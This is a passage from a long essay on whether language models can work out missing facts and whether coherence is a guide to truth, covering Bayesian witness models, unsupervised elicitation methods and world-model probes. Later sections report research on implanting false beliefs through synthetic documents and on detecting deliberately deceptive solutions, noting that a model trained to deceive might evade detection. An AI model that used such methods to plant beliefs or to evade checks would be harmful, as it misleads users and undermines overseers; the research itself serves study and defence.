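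So far, no historical model has rediscovered a major scientific result. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks larger models would not succeed either. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes between deducing consequences from premises, which he thinks models can plausibly do, and forming new premises to explain observations. General relativity required new premises. Physicists in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit deviated slightly from Newton's predictions, but this did not imply curved space-time, and other explanations were available.

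If this is right, Hassabis's test requires more than self-completion. The truths known in 1911 may have supported the theory without determining it, so a model could be excellent at inference and still fail. Zahavy's stronger claim, that language models are structurally incapable of forming such premises, is more doubtful. Zhang reports that in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although he added that it had also drawn on ideas already in the literature.

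### A theorem that nobody had proved

Models are most likely to work out missing facts in mathematics, because proofs connect its truths. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, notes that Lean can verify the proof, although human experts did not yet understand it. Lean is a programming language for proofs whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

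The hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, but the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement in simpler terms. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the divisors of a whole number *n*, and let *H*ₙ be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Then for every *n* from 1 upwards,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + e^(*H*ₙ) ln *H*ₙ

For *n* = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Anyone can check more cases, but however many they check, establishing the statement for all *n* requires a proof, which uses only axioms and rules that mathematicians had written down long before.

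This is a pure case of self-completion, because a system that had learned from human text proved something no one had proved before. Leakage therefore cannot explain the result. The proof also required a far longer chain of inference than any of the questions about film directors. Whatever keeps a model from reversing a sentence in a single pass does not prevent long deductions when a system can write down its steps and check them.

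Most factual subjects lack the features that made this possible. A mathematical proof has few premises, and many textbooks state them in full, but the facts needed to work out what happened at a particular meeting in 1911 may not survive anywhere. A valid proof is also as certain after a thousand steps as after one, whereas if each step of a historical argument is independently 95% likely to be right, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of being right throughout.

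Whether a program can check the answer also matters. A system looking for a proof can try many wrong ideas, because Lean will reject them. Humphries also describes GPT-6.2 Astra researching an open historical problem from start to finish and forming its own hypotheses. No program can certify the answer to such a problem, so a historian has to judge how well the documents support it.

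## Whether coherence is a guide to truth, and can correct a model

Most subjects have no checker like Lean, but a reasoner can still ask whether a statement fits with everything else that seems true. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how strongly such a fit supports the statement's truth.

The classical objection is that many false accounts are also coherent. Bertrand Russell's example was the statement that Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop of Oxford, was never hanged, but it is easy to invent a murder, a trial and newspaper reports that all agree with the hanging. Russell added that a novelist with enough imagination could invent a whole past for the world that fitted everything we now know. He was attacking the coherence theory of truth, but the objection also counts against the weaker claim that coherence is a reason for belief,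 since a well-plotted detective novel is more coherent than most police files.

Coherentists reply that it matters where the statements came from. A novelist makes up each statement to fit the others, so it is no surprise that they fit. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described witnesses who are each rather unreliable, but who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. If the story were false, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Lewis thought that each witness also needed some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough, because once enough witnesses agreed, truth would be the only good explanation.

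### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Suppose that ten suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime, and two independent witnesses each name the culprit correctly 40% of the time. When they are wrong, they are equally likely to name any of the other nine. If both name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is

0.4² / [0.4² + 9 × (0.6/9)²] = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

Each witness is wrong more often than right, but their agreement is strong evidence because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same name. If a third witness agreed, the probability would rise to 96%.

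Both of Lewis's conditions matter here. If the second witness just repeats the first, the probability stays at 40%. If both witnesses guess at random, each is right 10% of the time, and the same formula gives 10%, the same as before either witness spoke. So in this simple model, Lewis was right about initial credibility and BonJour was wrong.

Now suppose the ten suspects are five pairs of identical twins, and a mistaken witness always names the culprit's twin. Two witnesses both name the culprit 16% of the time and both name the twin 36% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. Their agreement is worse evidence than a single statement, and a third witness who agreed would reduce the probability to 23%.

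Misprints in a training text are like the scattered errors, while a popular misconception or a consistent false rule is like the twin. Copying is also a problem, because a hundred websites that took a date from the same encyclopedia article count as only one source for it.

### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

Bovens and Hartmann show in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

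They consider sets of any size in which each statement comes from its own source, and the sources are independent and partially reliable. Let *x* be the chance that a source reports its statement if it is false, divided by the chance that it does so if it is true. A perfect source has an *x* of 0, and a source whose reports carry no information has an *x* of 1. Let *a*ᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* of the *n* statements are false. Once every source has reported, the probability that all the statements are true is

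*a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

The following two sets of three statements show what goes wrong.

| Probability before the reports | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 10% | 30% |
| Exactly two false | 80% | 0% |
| All three false | 0% | 60% |

With good sources (*x* = 0.1), the reports raise the probability that every statement in the set is true to 85% for A and 77% for B. With weak sources (*x* = 0.5), they raise it to 29% for A and 31% for B. Both sets started at 10%, and their sources are equally reliable. If more coherence always meant more credibility when other things are equal, A would have to be more coherent than B with good sources and less coherent with weak ones. But how well statements fit together should not depend on how reliable their sources are.

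*Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, by the same two philosophers, settles for a partial ranking. One set counts as more coherent than another only if it does better at every level of reliability, so A and B cannot be ranked against each other.

Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* gives a logically unrelated proof of a similar conclusion. In his scenario, each witness is either completely reliable or guessing, and nobody knows which, so agreement also raises the probability that the witnesses are reliable. Suppose two such witnesses name the same suspect. If each has a 10% chance of being reliable, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 33% with ten suspects and 60% with two. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, it is 93% with ten suspects and 90% with two.

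Witnesses are less likely to agree by chance on one name out of ten than on one out of two, but each of the ten suspects was also less likely to be guilty at the start. Which of these matters more depends on the witnesses, so any measure that counts one agreement as more coherent than the other will rank the two wrongly for some witnesses.

Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven (2007) point out that both results are meant to hold for every definition of coherence, so a defender cannot avoid them by proposing a better measure. The results' assumptions are easier to dispute. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann hold the wrong things equal, and that their result does not follow under other plausible conditions.

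Both proofs are consistent with the calculation in which two witnesses raised the probability from 40% to 80%. But they imply that a developer cannot tell how far to trust a model from the coherence score of its answers alone, because the model's reliability also depends on how accurate the individual answers are and whether their errors are independent.

### Removing contradictions from a model's answers

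The simplest way to use coherence on a model is to find contradictions among its answers and remove them. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that accepted that both giraffes and spiders give live birth. The paper's system asked a model for reasons for each possible answer to a question, then for reasons for those reasons, building a network that averaged more than 350 statements. It also recorded the model's confidence in each statement and each inference. A separate program then looked for the changes that would remove contradictions with the least loss of confidence.

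Confidence plays the role here that entrenchment plays in belief revision. Kassner and colleagues report that the repairs raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming overall accuracy, which is a weaker result than improving it. If a model is confident in a false belief, the repair that overrides the least confidence may be to give up a true one.

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for consistency in a model's activations instead of its answers. The model reads each claim twice, for example as "Is copper a metal? Yes" and "Is copper a metal? No". A probe, which is a simple function of the activations, turns the two readings into probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that the version with "Yes" or "No" is true. Nobody tells the probe which version is right. Training only reduces

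(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 100%. The right-hand term penalises the uninformative solution of giving 50% to everything.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the method did better on ten datasets than asking the model directly. But the method is open to a version of Russell's objection, since truth is only one of many properties that change when "Yes" becomes "No". If the prompt mentions a character with opinions about the claims, "the character agrees with this" passes the test just as well as "this is true". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probe could pick up the character's opinions instead of the truth.

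### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, demand more of a set of answers than freedom from contradiction. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for the "true" and "false" labels that best predict one another. It scores a set of labels as

U = α × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

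Here *y*ᵢ is the label of claim *x*ᵢ. To get the probability of *y*ᵢ, the algorithm prompts a base model to label *x*ᵢ given the other claims and their labels. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets how much prediction counts relative to contradictions.

An example from the paper uses four claims: "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Labelling honesty and correct code as more harmless scores well, because each label makes the other more likely. Labelling honesty and hacking as more harmless is also logically consistent, but it scores worse because the labels do not reflect a single idea of harmlessness.

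There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an old one, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and chooses the one with the highest score.
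4. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount *d*, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/T).
5. It goes back to picking a claim, with a slightly smaller T.

T starts at 10, where a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted. When T falls to 2, the chance is 8%. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from getting stuck with its random starting labels. Because the algorithm can relabel old claims, it usually recovers from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

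ICM's explicit consistency check covers only pairs of claims. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives an example of three claims that are consistent in pairs but not together: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ICM could catch such a conflict only if the conflict made the labels harder to predict from one another.

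Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels ICM produced and tested them on new examples. They did the same with reference labels, which were correct answers for the mathematics and misconceptions tasks and one person's judgement of each pair for the preference task. The table also gives their best results from contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Reference labels | ICM |
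|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a mathematical problem correct? | 67.0% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question about a common misconception true? | 63.0% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

Without any examples or training, the same models were right 48% to 60% of the time. ICM had no source of information about the world other than the model, so the improvement came from getting the model to apply what it had already learned. This is useful, but it falls short of correcting the training data.

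ICM's labels were also more useful than their accuracy would suggest. When Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until their accuracy matched ICM's, a model given those examples did substantially worse than one given ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better, even when the labels are wrong.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They counted poems that mentioned the sun as better than poems that did not, and used a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. On the task about helpful and harmless replies, ICM also needed the check for contradictions. Without it, the search almost always gave every claim the same label, because that makes each label easy to predict from the rest.

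ICM can also recover a point of view that has no special connection with truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used it to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Predictions were 71.7% accurate with example answers generated by ICM, and 71.2% accurate with real answers. The gains were substantial for Turkey and Jordan, but there was no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and there was a loss for Brazil. ICM searches for whichever pattern the model has learned well enough to predict the labels, and an accurate view of the facts is only one such pattern.

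### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM's results. On the task about helpful replies, a model shown a single example with a random label scored within one percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. On that task and the mathematical one, fine-tuning the model on its own untrained answers, with contradictions removed, nearly matched ICM. ICM's high scores are therefore weaker evidence for the power of coherence than they seem.

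The questions about misconceptions needed more than this, but the check for contradictions may have revealed some of their answers. It required all the false answers to a question to have the same label, even if they contradicted one another. A model that labelled one of them false could then label the rest correctly without having learned anything about them.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On the task about helpful replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, which is worse than guessing, before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the search before the accuracy fell, but the method is meant for people who don't have them.

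Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy, along with contrast-consistent search and several others. They gave each mathematical problem a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense lowered it by less than 2.

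They also used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact that varied independently in accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by politics than by accuracy. A political outlook is also a coherent system, and in these statements it was evidently easier for the model to recognise than truth.

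In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. Ideally, a method would give the mathematics confident scores and the political claims scores near the middle. All the unsupervised methods gave the political claims scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where nobody can check the answers.

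### Whether the training text rules out coherent falsehoods

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ as

log₂ P(*a*₁) + log₂ P(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ P(*a*ₙ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

where a pretrained model supplies the probabilities. With the sign reversed, this is the length of the answers in bits, so the most coherent answers are the ones that the model can compress most. They prove that favouring compressible answers gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy, among methods of this kind, when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the right answers. They stress that this guarantee concerns the worst case, and does not show that the method beats others in practice.

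They also reply to the worry that a search for coherence might end in a conspiracy theory. The model starts the search having already learned from a vast amount of text, so a theory that contradicts most of that text will have a low probability. This reply relies on the quality of the training text rather than on coherence. It is a good answer if the errors in the text are rare or scattered, but much weaker if a falsehood is widespread and consistent, since Krestnikov's models predicted such falsehoods as easily as truths.

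Maximising coherence can also be the wrong aim even when the model's probabilities are right. In an example from the paper, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody has it on only one. While 35% have mustard on burgers and 35% have ketchup on chips, only 17.5% do both. If someone has to guess a stranger's sauces, mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer. But each of those guesses has only a 30% chance of being right, so someone who wants as many correct guesses as possible would do better to guess mustard on the burger and ketchup on the chips.

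One experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can expose errors that a weak judge would miss. GPT-5 was asked to write honest solutions to difficult mathematical problems, and also solutions that were wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them separately. But when it was given solutions to several related problems together, the honest ones raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. As with Queloz's colluding witnesses, a deception is harder to keep up across many questions than in one. Qiu and colleagues caution that this deception was artificial, and that a model trained to deceive might avoid detection.

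In another experiment, they used coherence to improve a small model's answers to sets of 100 mathematical problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required knowing the correct answers. In early trials, the model's answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but bad. To reduce this, the researchers had the model draw half of its new answers from its original probabilities, so that the new answers did not depend entirely on those it had just produced.

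### Implanting false beliefs

If truth is systematic, it should be hard to teach a model a falsehood that conflicts with much of what it has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested this with 24 false claims. Some were about recent events that the training text did not cover, and some were about earlier events, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

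Their most effective method was to describe in detail a world in which the claim was true and have a language model write 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The models came to treat most of the claims as true. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, used the false figure even in indirectly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The models also kept to most of the implanted claims when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense, and even after four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

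Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, was tested on six claims with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it noted that 450°F conflicted with the common advice of 350°F, but it resolved the conflict the wrong way and settled on 450°F.

The egregious claims were more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer was a good predictor of how well training would instil the claim, with an *r*² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. Less plausible claims also needed more training documents.

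This is some support for Amodei's picture, but it does not show that the web as a whole resists falsehood. The inverse square law has many consequences, but many textbooks also state it explicitly. The model may resist the false law because it conflicts with other facts, or because the true one appeared so often in its training text. Separating these explanations would require comparing falsehoods whose true counterparts appear equally often in that text but have different numbers of consequences.

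Coherence also helped the model learn falsehoods. It learned a claim better when the documents stated it directly and agreed with the invented world. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and replacing well-known people and institutions with invented ones made no real difference. More varied documents changed the model's answers to direct questions little, but made it apply the claim far more widely. This may explain why Tian and Rizoiu's false claims about capitals spread so little, since their models had been given only bare statements, without the surrounding facts that would make them part of a different world.

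Slocum and colleagues also looked for traces of the implanted claims in the activations of a smaller model. Probes could distinguish most of the false claims from true statements, but not the invented recent events or three of the five earlier ones. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected the unusual wording of the generated documents rather than a sign that the model took the claims to be false.

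### Rewriting the training text

In June 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the language model Grok, proposed that Grok rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and that xAI then retrain it on the result. The plan depends on self-completion and self-correction on a very large scale.

This plan would work best for scattered errors in subjects whose truths are closely connected. For example, a model could correct the date of François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title and fill in ages from dates of birth and death. The plan would be far less reliable where a mistake is common and consistent, or where something like political leaning is easier for the model to recognise than truth.

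Rewriting would also make many independent sources depend on Grok. At present, a reader who finds the same claim in two unrelated books can treat them roughly like the two witnesses whose errors are independent. After the rewriting, both books would contain any mistake Grok made about the subject, so their agreement would be only weak evidence for the claim. The rewritten texts would also be consistent, varied and direct, and Slocum and colleagues found that such documents were especially effective at implanting false beliefs.

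Deleting supposed errors is riskier than adding inferences, because it can remove the evidence that would expose a mistake. In Queloz's example, a model might well delete the one record showing that the restaurant was closed, because three detailed, matching statements contradict it.

Qiu and colleagues suggest a similar project, in which a large reasoning model would think at length about everything in its training data and look for the beliefs that explain it most coherently. This does not require replacing the original text. If the originals remain available, a later model or human reader can still find the record about the restaurant.

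## Whether a model's picture of the world is itself coherent

Musk's plan assumes that a model has a single picture of the world from which it can rewrite everything else. But a model's picture may not be systematic, even if truth is. A pupil can memorise the multiplication table up to twelve and still be unable to multiply 13 by 14. A picture can also be more systematic than the events it describes. For example, a historian might explain every election by the price of bread, even if the elections had little to do with one another.

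A piecemeal representation can still predict very well. A city's layout is systematic, since the position of each street constrains the positions of the others. But a driver could manage with a notebook of rules such as "coming from the station and heading for the hospital, turn left at the bank". With enough entries, the notebook would predict nearly every turn taxi drivers make. Two of its rules might imply different locations for the bank, and nobody would notice until a road was closed and the driver had to find another way.

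A model can predict well without any picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, more than 99% of the possible positions have no full column. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven therefore nearly always predicts legal moves, although it keeps no record of the board.

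### Boards, maps and truth inside a network

The best-known evidence that networks form structured representations comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on transcripts that listed only the squares the players chose. A probe could read the state of the whole board from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is evidence that the network uses the board state, which a probe alone cannot show.

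Neel Nanda and colleagues strengthened the finding in 2023 by showing that a simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

Later tests were less favourable. Vafa and colleagues re-examined two of the original networks that earlier tests had rated about equally. One was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Many orders of play lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should allow the same continuations after each of them. The network trained on synthetic games usually did, but the one trained on championship games usually did not. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on them, the synthetic-game network still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship-game network failed immediately.

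*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. The researchers labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the usual design for language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it, though the training did help networks of other designs.

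When researchers retrained networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training had rewarded.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical figures and works of art, from the activations of Llama 2. Coordinates are systematic because the positions of cities determine all the distances and directions between them, so no two of these can conflict. But the model might still answer a question about distance from a memorised sentence instead of using the coordinates.

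*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives some reason for this worry. It tested whether models could apply a structure learned from the prompt to a new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than open models, especially when the structure was a simple line, but they did not fully solve the task.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a direction in a model's activations also separates true statements from false ones, perhaps because true statements tend to appear near other true ones in the training text. Probes trained on one set of simple statements worked on others, and changing the activations along this direction made a model treat false statements as true.

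Earlier probes had been fragile. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

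A truth direction that also works on negated statements still only labels statements one at a time, so a model could label two contradictory statements as true on different occasions.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of compass directions. They generated the routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The networks were not given the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under randomly altered distances (to imitate traffic), and some from random walks. The largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, and the random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens.

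The networks did well by ordinary standards. Given new pairs of start and end points, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible.

The researchers then tested whether a network treated two routes alike when they led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They also randomly replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones to simulate detours.

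| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Two routes to one place treated alike | Valid routes with a 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered distances | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns show the kind of evidence that supported the Othello result. A probe could identify the taxi's location more than 90% of the time, yet the first two networks hardly ever treated two routes to the same location as equivalent. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each step reduced the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths from 99% to 69%.

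The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map that each network's routes implied. Even the routes of the network trained on random walks required streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan.

Networks trained on Othello games and Manhattan routes learned more of the underlying structure when the play or driving was aimless than when it was skilled or efficient. Shortest routes pass through each place in only a few ways, so a network can predict them without learning what those ways have in common. Human writing is probably more like the efficient routes, since people choose what to say for a purpose and leave out most of what they could say. But it is far more varied than any list of taxi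 rides, so these networks are a limited guide to large language models.

Vafa and colleagues tested some language models on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The other models did so between 8% and 53% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

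### Planetary orbits

Astronomy offers a clearer case of two ways to predict the same thing. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other motions:

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies and *r* is the distance between them.

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison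 system given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

The five formulas may not describe anything the network computes, because a search for a formula will return one even when the predictions are mostly noise. Still, a network that already represented the force should have learned to output it easily.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the experiment's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, in a format that didn't encode that token 3,001 was next to token 3,002. The network had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86 between the true coordinates and those a probe could read. A network that represents position imprecisely cannot calculate 1/*r*² accurately.

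Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. What the networks then learned depended on how much of the past they could use:

- With the last 100 positions, a network represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).
- With only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

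So the networks with a long memory had a coherent model, but it was Kepler's rather than Newton's. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two, and these networks made better long-range predictions. Training for prediction therefore did not favor Newton's model. But unlike Newton's law, an ellipse fitted to past positions can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

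This weakens the claim that networks of this kind can only learn a patchwork. It gives less support to the idea that prediction alone leads to the deepest available system, since the researchers got Newton's model by withholding information that would have improved the predictions. They also knew in advance which quantities to look for.

### Asking for the same information in different ways

Researchers usually test a large language model's coherence by comparing its answers, because nobody has a complete description of what it ought to represent. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein studied the mistakes of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It made the same mistakes when they rephrased a question or translated it into another language, but it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different questions that relied on the same information.

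The first finding suggests that the mistakes come from something the model has stored, since random guesses would vary with the wording of the question. The second suggests that the model has stored more than one version of the same information. For instance, a model might put a town too far north whenever someone asks for its latitude, in English or in French, and still give correct distances from the town to its neighbours.

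People are inconsistent in similar ways. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both, even when the two versions of a problem seemed to require the same knowledge of the world. Lapses of attention don't fully explain the people's mistakes, because their accuracy was moderately stable when they saw the problems again (a correlation of 0.60).

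The strongest recent models are much more coherent on some tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for probabilities that should obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(*z*₁) P(X | *z*₁) + P(*z*₂) P(X | *z*₂) + …

Suppose a news source reports a claim, and a model estimates from the source's record that the source is 70% likely to be careful. If the model gives the claim a 90% chance of being true with a careful source and 50% with a careless one, its overall probability for the claim should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

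GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. This is a large improvement on the answers about share prices that Andrews and Sarkar collected, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison.

Three other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, had substantial gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, but its errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem for GLM but would not help Gemini.

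All seven models were nearly perfect when a synthetic problem stated every number, because they then only had to calculate. The hardest problems described the evidence in words and asked about a claim made up of several linked claims. Haiku's average gap on these problems was as large as the difference between 50% and 69%. Longer reasoning did not guarantee coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200.

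Within each model, larger gaps correlated with less accurate answers, at between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. The gap is still a useful sign of inaccuracy, because a developer can measure it without knowing the correct answers.

The main comparison used only 90 problems, and each problem supplied its own evidence. It therefore measures how coherently a model reasons about a short text, and a model could do that very well even if the knowledge stored in its parameters is incoherent. Earlier experiments on inference found the same contrast, with models combining facts in a prompt far better than facts they had to recall.

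In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, without giving them supporting documents. They chose clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference would explain contradictory replies. Another model sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average. All 20 replies were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

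Repeating a question is an easier test than approaching the same information from another direction. GPT-4o might have passed the easier test while failing Wolfram and Schein's. Graham and colleagues don't claim to have shown that these models are coherent.

When they asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, it took the same position every time, but a version that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of what it was. Several other versions fine-tuned on narrow subjects also contradicted themselves much more than the original. In a small trial with models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing ordinary data into the training restored their consistency. A model can evidently lose what coherence it has through a little further training on a narrow subject.

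### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs

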